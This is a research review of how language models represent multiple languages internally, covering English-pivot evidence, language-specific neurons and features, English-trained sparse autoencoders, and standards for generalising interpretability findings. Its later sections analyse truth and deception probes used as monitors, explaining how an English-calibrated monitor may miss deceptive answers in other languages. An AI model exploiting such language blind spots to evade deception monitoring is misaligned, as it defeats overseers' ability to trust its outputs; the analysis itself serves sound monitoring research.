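At layers 12 to 16, the vector already contained the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept to translate. (In Fierro and colleagues' factual prompts, the output language appeared relatively late, so the order depends on the task.) Dumas and colleagues changed the concept alone, getting "book" in Chinese, by patching at the position of the word to be translated instead of at the last token.

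A model with a separate concept of a book for each language could still produce all these answers if it also had a translation mechanism for each pair of languages. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the vectors for the same concept over five prompts, in which the word appeared in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The probability of the correct Chinese word rose, whereas averaging separate representations for each language should have produced an incoherent mixture. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages gave no such gain. Five other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the deliberately multilingual Aya 23 8B, also improved with the average across languages. Llama 2 7B could also define the concept from an averaged vector about as well as from the word itself.

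The findings of Dumas and colleagues are strong evidence against separate machinery for each language, at least for simple nouns. They did not test complex concepts or ones particular to a language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

However, the averaging test does not distinguish shared concepts from an English pivot. If Llama 2 converted all five words into the English "book", the average would combine five noisy copies of the same English representation, and the answer would improve for the same reason.

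Anthropic found similar sharing in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages and traced which internal features produced the answer. The same core features for smallness and for opposites were active in each language, and these activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

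That last result is hard to reconcile with Schut and colleagues' suggestion that larger models have more language-specific representations. Neither comparison is well controlled, since Schut and colleagues compared four models from four different developers and Anthropic's trend is based on few models. The question about "small" is also easy, and English, French and Chinese all have enormous amounts of training text.

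### Neurons that respond to one language

The best-known evidence for separate machinery comes from Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, who searched Llama 2 and BLOOM for neurons that are active mainly in one language. For each neuron, they measured the share of tokens in each language that activate it, scaled the shares to sum to one, and computed the entropy of the result:

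$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the scaled share for language $k$, and LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. With five languages, a neuron equally active in all of them scores 1.61, while one active on 40% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in each other language scores 0.43. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, switched off those for one language at a time, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting Wikipedia text in each language. They concluded that a model's ability in a language depends largely on a small set of such neurons, mostly in its first and last layers.

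Later papers give reasons to doubt that these neurons form a separate system for each language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the method can label a neuron language-specific even if several languages share it. For example, a neuron equally active in French and Spanish but silent in three other languages scores 0.69, which is still low. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) argues that script matters more than grammar, and calls the neurons "language-associated". A neuron that detects Chinese characters would get a low score even if all later processing were shared across languages.

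The test used to confirm these neurons' importance has a similar limitation. Predicting Wikipedia text requires correct spelling and word endings, so removing the neurons that assemble French words would make a model worse at French, no matter how much of its other processing was shared across languages.

*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) found that English has the fewest language-specific neurons in every model examined, while Quechua, Swahili and Tamil have very many in some models. The paper suggests that English-heavy training spreads English over many general features. If other languages use the same components as English, few neurons will be active only in English, whether the model pivots through English or uses concepts shared across languages.

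### Training models with and without English

All of these experiments used finished models that had English in their training text, usually a great deal of it. They can't establish whether a shared middle stage exists because of English or would have formed anyway. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, addressed this by training their own models, identical in design to each other and similar to GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. Only the mixture of languages changed:

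| Model | English | French, German, Arabic and Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 2.5% each |
| 2 | 70% | 7.5% each |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% each |
| 4 | 20% | 20% each |
| 5 | None | 25% each |

All five models had the same tokeniser, built from equal amounts of text in the five languages. They also had the same size and design, whereas Schut's comparison of Gemma with Aya mixes the effect of training languages with differences in size, design and vocabulary. The model trained without English is the most useful, because it has no English to pivot through and no other language with a larger share of the training data that could take its place.

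To see inside the models, Harrasse and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder uses sparse features, as a sparse autoencoder does, but instead of rebuilding the vector that enters an MLP, it predicts what the MLP will output, so it can stand in for the MLP's computation. In the cross-layer version, features found at one layer can contribute to the outputs of all later MLPs as well:

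$$z_\ell = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell} h_\ell + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{m}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'} z_\ell + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'}$$

The vector $h_\ell$ enters the MLP at layer $\ell$, $z_\ell$ lists the features active there, and $\hat{m}_{\ell'}$ is the predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell'$. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The predicted output at layer 5 is a sum of contributions from features at layer 5 and all earlier layers. A concept that persists through several layers needs only one feature instead of a copy in each layer, which makes circuits much simpler to draw.

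For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer, and kept the features responsible for 80% of the total effect. These form an attribution graph, a circuit made of features instead of heads and neurons. The researchers trained the transcoders on equal amounts of each language, since training mostly on English could make a model appear to rely on English more than it does. The transcoders reproduce the MLPs imperfectly (training stopped once they explained at least 70% of the variance), so the graphs leave out part of the computation.

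### Sharing peaks in the middle layers

Harrasse and colleagues scored each feature with the same kind of entropy that Tang used for neurons, scaled from 0 for a feature active in only one language to 1 for a feature equally active in all. They then averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that were active more often.

The average was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. All four models trained on some English showed this pattern, with English making up between 20% and 90% of their training data. The model trained without English showed the same rise and fall, with its peak at layers 5 and 6. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which the researchers did not train, was also more multilingual in its middle layers.

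So a shared middle stage does not require English or any other dominant language. This counts against the English pivot as a general explanation of how models come to handle many languages, but it doesn't show that English-heavy models avoid English. A shared stage could form for reasons unrelated to English and still end up closest to English words when 90% of the training text is English. That would fit both Wendler's results and the Japanese ones. Harrasse and colleagues allow for this possibility, but their entropy score can't test it, because a feature that is active in all five languages gets the same score whether or not it lies near English words.

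They go further and call the shared stage an architectural property, but the experiment hardly varied the architecture. Where it did, the pattern changed, with similar scores in every layer of their four-layer models, which were trained on simple stories. It is safer to say that the pattern forms in sufficiently deep transformers trained on several languages at once.

The result for the model without English also depends entirely on the entropy curve. A feature can be active in four languages without having the same function in each, and features for digits or sentence openings would score highly despite having no connection to meaning. Dumas and colleagues' averaging test would be much more convincing. If averaging a concept's vectors over French, German and Arabic helped this model translate into Chinese, the shared representation couldn't be English. Harrasse and colleagues have released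 the models, so other researchers could run this test.

### Circuits for particular words

In the four models with English, Harrasse and colleagues also traced individual prompts. For "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", which should continue with "seasons", the graphs had language-specific features at the beginning and end, and groups of multilingual features in between. Prompts about weekdays and opposites gave similar graphs. For prepositions, such as the "of" that follows "It was a piece", the model relied mainly on language-specific features. Schut and colleagues' split between content and grammatical words therefore also appears with a method that doesn't depend on decoding English tokens.

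A few features in the last layers seem to set the output language. Some are active on 50–100% of tokens in their language. Switching off one language's features and adding another's made the answer in the new language much more likely, but further adjustments were usually needed to make it the top answer. Languages that were more dominant in training had fewer such features, which suggests that English is the default and other languages need an explicit signal.

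The early layers differ because of tokenisation. Even with the balanced tokeniser, Arabic words averaged 1.97 tokens and English words 1.53. Of the Arabic tokens, 89% were fragments with no meaning of their own, compared with 58% of English tokens. The models used their first few layers to reassemble Arabic words. The more a language's words were split, the weaker the connection from those words to the features needed for the answer (correlation −0.82).

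The middle stage was also less available in some languages. The model trained on 90% English failed to give the opposite of "men" in Arabic, and its Arabic graph lacked a group of features for men and women that was active in most of the other languages. These features appeared in Arabic in the models trained on 50% English or less. Artificially adding them to the 90% English model produced the right answer. The researchers tried a range of strengths and kept the best, so the result shows that the features can produce the answer, but is weaker evidence that their absence caused the error.

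Harrasse and colleagues report that 77–84% of the features specific to other languages are also specific to English, and they interpret the rise in this overlap as convergence towards English. But they define a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the text that activates it is in that language. A feature could therefore be specific to two languages only if the text that activates it were split exactly evenly between them. Overlaps this large don't fit that definition, so these figures are best disregarded.

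### What model size and choice of languages leave open

The 12-layer models had the pattern and the four-layer ones didn't, so depth matters in small models. Nobody has repeated the experiment without English at the scale of Llama 2 70B or in current commercial models. Anthropic's comparison suggests that larger models share more machinery across languages, even though they have more capacity to keep it separate. Training a large model without English would be expensive, and few developers have reason to do it.

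In every training mixture where one language dominated, that language was English. Training a model on 90% Arabic and no English would test whether the middle layers move towards whichever language is most common, and whether French prompts then fail in the way that Arabic ones did. Even the most English-heavy mixture was 2.5% Chinese, compared with 0.13% for Llama 2. The sharing between languages found at the higher percentage might not occur at the lower one, although Llama 2 was trained on far more Chinese text in absolute terms.

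All five languages have plenty of text on the web. Arabic and Chinese add variety in script and grammar, but none of the five builds words with long chains of suffixes, as Turkish does. Harrasse and colleagues also did not examine how much the results vary between training runs, which matters because Trott found that even the layer where a simple attention head appears can change with the random seed.

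### How far a shared middle stage justifies studying only English

If large models process languages separately in their early and late layers but use shared features in the middle, a researcher who traces how a model gets from "small" to "large" in English can reasonably expect the same middle step in French. That expectation is weaker for a language with little training text, because its prompts may not activate the shared features, as happened when a model was asked in Arabic for the opposite of "men".

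Someone who studies only English could wrongly conclude that the outer stages are minor. English words are mostly whole tokens, so the early layers have little to reassemble, and English seems to be the default output language, so the late layers have little to convert. But late layers can also matter more in English than in another language. In Zhang and colleagues' past-tense experiment, the late MLPs mattered in English and hardly at all in Chinese.

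Many of the published circuits also depend on late layers. The Name Mover Heads of GPT-2 small are in layers 9 and 10 of 12, and the main agreement heads in Gemma 2B are in layers 13 and 17 of 18. In Harrasse's 12-layer models, sharing between languages peaks earlier, at layers 5 and 6. Layer numbers don't correspond exactly between models, and Zhang and colleagues also found Name Movers in a Chinese model, so a late circuit may still generalise. But showing that it does requires testing that circuit, because sharing in the middle layers is weak evidence of sharing near the output.

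For the middle layers, results from English can at least suggest a hypothesis that is easy to test. A researcher can copy the relevant value from an English run into a Turkish one and see whether the answer changes as predicted, much as Fierro and colleagues did with relations such as "capital of". This approach does not work for the early layers, because a mechanism that assembles Turkish words from their suffixes is not used when the prompt is in English.

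## Features and directions learned from English text

Researchers often study models with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and probes (simple classifiers that each look for one property). They usually train both on English text. A tool trained only on English text can't capture mechanisms that English prompts never use, so a researcher who runs Turkish prompts through the model will still see only what features learned from English can describe.

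### What an English-trained autoencoder can represent

SAE training rewards reconstructing a model's activations accurately from few features, so a feature is useful only if it often helps with this on the training text. For example, the Turkish verb ending "-miş" can mark that the speaker learned of an event second-hand. Suppose a model has a direction for this meaning, and a feature for it would help on one token in 50 of Turkish text but one in 100,000 of mostly English text (these numbers are invented). Training on the mostly English text would reward the feature 1/2,000 as much, and the SAE would probably use its capacity for something else.

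When an SAE trained on English processes Turkish, its reconstruction may omit part of the vector for the suffix "-miş". The SAE may also approximate the vector with several features learned from English, perhaps one for rumours and one for the past tense. A researcher would then see several features where the model represents a single property.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, measured how much such an SAE loses. They trained it on Llama-3-8B's activity over 250 million tokens of the largely English Pile. They then replaced the model's vectors in a middle layer with the SAE's copies and calculated

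$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's error in predicting the next token. A score of 100% means that the copies work as well as the originals, and 0% that they work no better than zeros.

| Language | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| French | 92.9% |
| English | 92.6% |
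| Indonesian | 92.1% |
| German | 90.3% |
| Dutch | 90.0% |
| Japanese | 87.6% |
| Finnish | 85.8% |
| Turkish | 85.2% |
| Chinese | 81.2% |

The SAE's copies lose about twice as much in Turkish as in English, and two and a half times as much in Chinese. They are as good in French and Indonesian as in English, so the SAE doesn't do worse on every other language. The score also doesn't measure whether the features have sensible meanings, since an SAE could copy a Finnish vector quite well with a jumble of English features.

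### Grammatical features shared by many languages

Brinkmann and colleagues used their SAEs to test whether models share grammatical concepts across 23 languages. They trained a separate probe for each concept in each language, such as past tense in Turkish, and estimated which SAE features influenced each probe most. They compared the 32 most influential features for the same concept in different languages. The overlap reached 50%, and one feature was among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that mark it. Sharing was about equally common in Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and in Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages.

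Ablating every feature that ranked in the top 32 for at least two languages cut the average accuracy of Llama's probes to 61%, which is close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of those features cut it to 64%, so most of the drop came from a small number of very multilingual features.

The researchers also changed one feature at a time while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely affected the other concepts, but for some concepts changing one feature was not enough. The researchers had to tune the strength of the change for each concept and language, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense.

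An English-trained SAE is biased towards finding features that languages share. It has few features that only Turkish would use, so the top 32 for Turkish will largely be features that English uses too, even if the model also has separate mechanisms for Turkish. The ablation gives some protection against this error. If separate mechanisms carried much of the information, and the ablation left in place the part of the activations that the SAE can't reconstruct, the Turkish probe should have stayed accurate. Average accuracy was near chance, which makes that unlikely for most languages, but an individual language could still be an exception.

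### Features that respond to one language

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features specific to one language. They scored each feature by its average activation in one language minus its average in the others. In Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, most of the nine languages they tested besides English had one feature that stood out. Ablating a language's top two features made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and had far less effect on its predictions in the other languages.

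Such features respond to context as well as to individual words. A French noun activated the Spanish feature more strongly, and the French feature less, when it came at the end of a Spanish sentence. The effect was smaller for Korean nouns. This counts against the suspicion raised earlier that language-specific neurons merely detect a script.

In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked "language-specific" feature for French was also one of the top two for Spanish. The model may treat the two languages alike in those layers, or the SAE's training data, which was mainly English, may have included too little French and Spanish for it to learn a separate feature for each. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that none of their SAEs were trained on curated multilingual data.

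They also used the features as a switch, adding a vector that changes the output language only at tokens where the relevant features were active. This produced the intended language more often than adding a plain vector everywhere in 21 of 27 combinations of model and language. All six exceptions were in Thai, Chinese or Arabic. (The switched version also acted on three layers and the plain one on a single layer, so the comparison isn't only about the features.)

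English-specific features are easy to mislabel. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* identified 540 language-specific features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B and had a language model describe them. It described one English feature as a mix of conversational fragments and filler words, and another as the numbers, dates and conjunctions of formal writing, without mentioning English in either description. Someone who looked only at English examples could not notice the omission and might expect the first feature to respond to Turkish conversation.

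### Autoencoders trained on 21 languages

If English training text causes these problems, multilingual text should help. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) tests this with pairs of SAEs that differ only in whether their Wikipedia training text was in English or in 21 languages. For each target language, the researchers steered the model by adding the difference between the SAE's average features for that language and for the others. The model received instructions in one language to translate an English sentence, and the added features were meant to push the output into another.

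These are the results at layers that the researchers' selection rule picked out. The quality score, COMET, is an automatic rating of the translation.

| Model and layer | In intended language, 21-language SAE | In intended language, English SAE | Quality, 21-language SAE | Quality, English SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | 54.4% | 52.2% | 73.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 23 | 24.3% | 21.7% | 58.2 | 55.3 |
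| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 13 | 58.2% | 62.1% | 66.3 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 57.0% | 60.9% | 73.3 | 71.6 |

The paper concludes that multilingual SAEs consistently do better on both measures, but its figures are more mixed. In Gemma, the multilingual SAEs did better by small margins. In Llama, they gave better translations at most layers, but the English SAEs reached the intended language more often at four of the five layers tested.

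The English SAEs probably do so well because this task doesn't need a feature for Turkish. The researchers computed the added vector from real Turkish text, so it can combine dozens of English features that together point in roughly the right direction. Steering is therefore a weak test of whether any single feature means the same thing in Turkish. Each SAE was also trained on only about 123 million tokens, which gave the multilingual version about 6 million per language. Longer training might widen the gap.

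Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for the same Llama model, reached the intended language in at most 2.4% of translations in this experiment. The paper attributes this partly to Llama Scope's English-heavy training data, but the English-only SAEs reached about 60% at several layers, so the main cause is probably something else.

### Forcing features to match across languages

Another approach is to train the SAE to give matching features for matching content. Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tried this in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, using 250 school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Five small models reasoned through each problem in each language. For each model, the researchers kept only the problems it solved in all six languages, which left 202 for Qwen3-4B but only 60 for Llama 3.2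 3B.

They trained two SAEs on each of 78 layers across the five models. The baseline SAE only had to copy the model's vectors, using at most 128 features at a time. The geometry-invariant SAE (GI-SAE) had a second loss as well:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\log\frac{\sum_{j \in P_i} e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{\cos(f_i, f_j)}{0.1}$$

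Here $f_i$ is the list of features at one token, $B$ is a batch of tokens, and $P_i$ contains the other tokens in the batch from the same maths problem. Suppose a batch has one other token from the same problem, with a cosine similarity of 0.9, and one from a different problem, with a similarity of 0.5. The fraction is $e^9/(e^9 + e^5)$, or 0.98, and the loss is 0.02. If the similarities were swapped, the loss would be 4.02. Training therefore makes the features for one problem more similar, whatever the language.

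Bogdanov and Huang tested whether the matching features have the same function in different languages by swapping their values between languages. For example, they took the features that were active in both the English and the Chinese reasoning on a problem, and gave them their Chinese values during the English run. They measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed at the end of the reasoning, and divided by the number of features swapped. If a feature means the same in both languages, the change should be small.

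| Model | Features shared, baseline SAE | Features shared, GI-SAE | Average rise in similarity score | Layers where swaps became less disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 16–67% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 24–69% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4–6% | 1–17% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87–96% | 85–94% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 9–39% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |

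The similarity score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two languages' vectors are arranged and has a maximum of 1. CKA rose at nearly every layer, but swaps became less disruptive at only 39 of the 78.

Qwen improved at every layer in both sizes. Llama had the largest rise in similarity but mostly didn't benefit from it. Five of its seven improved layers were the last five tested, and the improvement there depends on dividing total disruption by the number of shared features. At the last layer tested, total disruption was about 0.07 for both SAEs, but it was spread over 22 shared features in GI-SAE and only 5 in the other SAE. Phi improved mainly in its first six layers.

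In Gemma, swaps became more disruptive at all 16 layers. Its baseline SAE already shared about 90% of its active features between languages. But at the layer Bogdanov and Huang checked, swapping in values from a different maths problem was slightly less disruptive than swapping in values from the same one. Many of the shared features are therefore probably general-purpose ones that are active during any maths problem, which makes the overlap weaker evidence of common reasoning.

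The second loss changed the SAE but not the model, so a higher similarity score can reflect a change in the SAE alone. Only the swaps test whether the model itself processes the languages alike. The loss also doesn't specifically reward matches between languages, because two tokens from the same English solution count as a match. GI-SAE could lower the loss by encoding which problem a token came from, for example from the numbers involved. GI-SAE also reconstructed the model's vectors less accurately, typically with 1.5 to 2 times the baseline's error.

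Bogdanov and Huang examined what the most consistently shared features respond to. Most responded to the end of the answer, such as the full stop after the final number, and one responded to the verb just before that number ("ist" in German, "es" in Spanish). These features do match across languages, but they have little to do with arithmetic. When the researchers repeated the swaps at six layers with differently scaled vectors, the conclusion changed at three of them, all in Llama and Phi, and stayed the same for Qwen.

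### Truth and deception probes outside English

Developers could use probes to watch for dishonest or harmful output, and a probe trained on English would be much more useful if it worked in every language. Work on grammar gives some reason for hope. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that probes trained to recognise grammatical English sentences also worked to some extent in Swedish, Dutch, Italian, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well.

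Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, tested probes that detect hallucinations (answers that don't match the source text) on Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many people in South Asia type. The table shows AUROC, the chance that a probe correctly ranks a random pair of one hallucinated and one faithful answer. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | English probe, after the answer | Hindi probe, after the answer | English probe, before the answer | Hindi probe, before the answer |
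|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.924 | 0.963 | 0.898 | 0.953 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.939 | 0.991 | 0.917 | 0.939 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.934 | 0.964 | 0.876 | 0.943 |

The English probes did well, but the design favoured the Hindi ones. Singh made each Hinglish question by replacing some words in a Hindi question with English ones, so the Hindi probes' training data included the original of every test item.

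A bigger problem is that an answer was labelled faithful only if enough of its words matched a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words, or in English instead of Hindi, could count as a hallucination. By this measure, Mistral was faithful in 60.9% of English answers and under 1% of Hinglish ones (at most 22 of 2,242), although the passage it had just read contained the answer. The probes may partly be detecting the wording or language of an answer. Singh also cites work by Alvi and colleagues, which found that hallucination probes transferred strongly from English to French, Bangla and Amharic, a more varied set of languages.

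The highest scores come from *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), where a probe trained on English lies by Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, had an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The test used simple facts about capital cities. In a related test across subjects, every lie followed an instruction to play a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. Nyoma warns that the probe may have learned to recognise the game. If the translated prompts kept that contrast, a probe that detected only the game would also score 1.000 in all four languages. Adding the deception direction to honest runs produced incoherent text rather than lies, so the model may not use that direction to lie.

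*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight earlier probes on role-play. One probe builds on work by Bürger and colleagues and was trained on true and false statements about cities and translations from Spanish. The translation statements are English sentences about Spanish words, so a good score on them doesn't show that the probe works on Spanish text.

On toxicity, Brinkmann and colleagues cite Li, Yong and Bach, who found in 2024 that training a model to be less toxic in one language also makes it less toxic in others. This suggests that the languages share something relevant, but it doesn't show how accurately a toxicity probe trained on English would work in other languages. Researchers have also found that models encode refusal in similar ways across languages.

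### What a monitor tested only in English can promise

A high AUROC in a new language isn't enough for a working monitor. AUROC measures only whether deceptive answers score higher than honest ones, while a monitor also needs a threshold at which it raises an alarm. In this invented example, the developer chose a threshold of 0.5 from English data:

| Language | Honest answers score | Deceptive answers score | AUROC | Result with a threshold of 0.5 |
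|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1–0.3 | 0.7–0.9 | 1.0 | Catches every deceptive answer, no false alarms |
| Hindi | 0.6–0.7 | 0.8–0.9 | 1.0 | Raises an alarm at every answer |
| Turkish | 0.05–0.15 | 0.3–0.4 | 1.0 | Never raises an alarm |

The probe separates the answers perfectly in all three languages, but the monitor works only in English. A new threshold would fix this, but setting one requires labelled examples in Hindi and Turkish. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) applies an English probe for unsafe requests to other languages and treats lower confidence as a sign that a language represents the concept separately. Lower confidence could also come from a shift like the Turkish one in the table, even if the languages fully share the concept.

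Checking the monitor in a new language takes a fair number of examples. If it catches 59 deceptive Turkish answers out of 59, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such answers. With 22 out of 22, the miss rate could still be as high as 13%. These limits apply only to answers like the ones tested. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that truth probes transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie came earlier. A developer who tests short English conversations and then monitors long Turkish ones has changed both the language and the length.

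A developer who tests a monitor only in English can measure its rates of misses and false alarms for the tested model, on English conversations similar to the test set. The developer has some reason to expect a usable signal in Turkish, but doesn't know the error rates there, so a lack of alarms in Turkish is very weak evidence that the model is honest.

Translating the Turkish conversation into English first would not solve this for a deception probe, which reads the model's internal state while the model writes its Turkish answer. Running the model on the translation would produce a different state. Translation makes more sense for detecting toxicity, because a message's toxicity depends mostly on its text.

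## Standards for claiming that a finding is general

Someone who has tested a monitor or traced a circuit only in English can say very little about how it works in Turkish. Nobody seems to have published a complete standard for claiming that a finding is general. But linguists, psychologists and interpretability researchers have each proposed parts of one, and with a few additions these parts make a workable procedure.

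### Naming the language and the target population

The easiest proposal to follow is the Bender rule, under which researchers always name the language they are working on. In The Gradient's *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages*, the linguist Emily Bender traces it to a 2011 list of dos and don'ts, which included naming the language "even if it's English". Bender warned that leaving English unnamed makes work look independent of any particular language. The idea caught on in 2019, when four researchers separately began calling it by Bender's name.

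Bender calls naming the language studied a bare minimum. Like Blasi and colleagues, Bender objects to a double standard that treats work on languages other than English as language-specific, but not work on English. English has properties that many languages lack, such as spaces between words. Some English words also match the field names in a database, which gives software a shortcut. Bender also recommends data statements, which record the variety of the language, who produced the text and why the researchers chose that text.

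A paper should name the language it studied, but readers also need to know which other languages the claim covers. In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) proposed that every empirical paper in psychology include a statement that identifies the target population and justifies extending the result to it. They argue that readers otherwise assume the broadest possible generalisation. The statement should cover participants, materials, procedures and the historical moment. For a finding about a circuit, it would cover languages, prompts, tasks and models.

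Naming a broad population exposes a claim to more tests. A psychologist who makes a claim about all adults accepts that a replication with any group of adults is a fair test. Similarly, a researcher who makes a claim about "language models" accepts that a failure on Swahili text in a small Chinese model counts against it.

### Choosing languages by structure

Many researchers who test several languages call their selection "typologically diverse". Ploeger, Poelman and colleagues (2024), in *What is "Typological Diversity" in NLP?*, found 110 papers that make this claim. Four never named their languages, and the others used a median of 11. English was the most common, followed by German, Russian and Finnish, and no language from the Americas appeared in more than ten papers. The least diverse selection was English, French and Spanish. Many papers gave no reason for their selection, and most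 of the others described its diversity only after the languages had been chosen.

Ploeger, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *A Principled Framework for Evaluating on Typologically Diverse Languages*, borrow a sampling method from linguistics that distinguishes the universe (all the languages a claim is about), the frame (the languages a researcher can draw from) and the sample. In a circuit study, the frame contains only languages that the model has learned and for which someone can write prompts, so a claim about a larger universe needs a separate argument.

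The usual shortcut is to pick languages from different families. This is unreliable, because for 32% of the languages in Grambank, a database of grammatical features, the most similar language belongs to another family. Ploeger and colleagues instead measure structural distance directly:

$$\text{dist}(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{d}{|s|}\sum_{f \in s}(a_f - b_f)^2}$$

Here $a_f$ is 1 if language $a$ has feature $f$ (definite articles, for instance) and 0 if it doesn't. The total number of features is $d$, and $s$ is the set of features recorded for both languages. The factor $d/|s|$ compensates for missing entries in the database.

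The selection starts with the language that is most distant from all the others, and then adds the one furthest from it. After that there are two options. MaxSum adds the language with the largest total distance to those already chosen, while MaxMin adds the one whose nearest chosen neighbour is furthest away. Suppose that a researcher has chosen languages A and B, which are 0.80 apart (the numbers are invented):

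| Candidate | Distance to A | Distance to B | Total | Distance to the nearer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.78 | 0.30 | 1.08 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

MaxSum picks C, which is extreme but fairly similar to B. MaxMin picks D, which resembles neither. MaxSum therefore suits researchers who want to test a claim against unusual languages, while MaxMin suits those who want languages that are as independent as possible.

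The choice of languages can change results enormously. Ploeger and colleagues compared samples of 20 languages on a dataset where models sort Bible verses into six topics in 1,506 languages. The table shows accuracy in percent for three multilingual models:

| Languages | mBERT | XLM-R large | Glot500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 most common in earlier "diverse" samples | 39.7 | 59.7 | 54.6 |
| 20 at random (average of ten draws) | 14.3 | 12.4 | 16.8 |
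| 20 chosen by MaxMin | 13.7 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| 20 chosen by MaxSum | 12.7 | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| All 1,506 | 13.7 | 10.1 | 14.4 |

On the convenient languages, XLM-R appeared six times as accurate as it was overall. Most of that gap probably comes from training text rather than grammar, since the popular languages were also the most common in the models' training data. On average, random samples came about as close to the true figure as MaxMin samples did. The main advantage of choosing languages by structure is coverage, because a small random sample can easily miss a rare type of grammar.

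Ploeger and colleagues suggest that about 20 languages adequately cover the features in Grambank. That means the sample includes most values of each feature, but not most combinations of values, such as verb-final order together with verbs that agree with their objects.

Grambank also doesn't cover scripts or training text, so a circuit study has to vary those separately. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) advises researchers to first identify what varies, whether language, script, tense or meaning. Hindi and Urdu are a useful pair for isolating script, because their everyday grammar is nearly the same but their scripts differ. Rewriting Hindi prompts in Latin letters would isolate script even better, although a model has probably seen less Hindi in that form.

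### What a study with no failures can show

Suppose that a finding fails in a share $p$ of all languages. The chance that $n$ randomly drawn languages all pass is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For two languages, this gives $1 - \sqrt{0.05}$, or 0.78. A finding that passed in both could still fail in up to 78% of languages.

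| Randomly drawn languages, all passing | Share of languages that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 11 | 24% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

These are best cases, because researchers rarely draw languages at random. The language in which they discovered the circuit also doesn't count as a test, because they chose the task and method to work in that language. A study that finds a circuit in English and confirms it in Spanish has therefore tested it in only one language, Spanish.

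Related languages also tend to agree with each other. The 29 languages in the agreement study by Gidi and colleagues come from only four families (Indo-European, Uralic, Turkic and Sino-Tibetan). If languages in the same family always gave the same result, the sample would amount to four independent draws, and the limit would be 53% instead of 10%. The truth lies somewhere between the two. (Gidi and colleagues measured degrees of similarity and did not grade languages as passing or failing, so these figures only describe what a sample like theirs could support.)

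Filtering out languages weakens the bound further. Gidi and colleagues started with 34 languages and lost five in every model. If all five counted as failures, the bound for a random sample of 34 would be 28%. The finding may hold in the lost languages, but a reader can't rule out that it fails there. Researchers should account for every language they considered, as medical researchers do for patients who drop out of trials, and report how many they lost at each step for each model.

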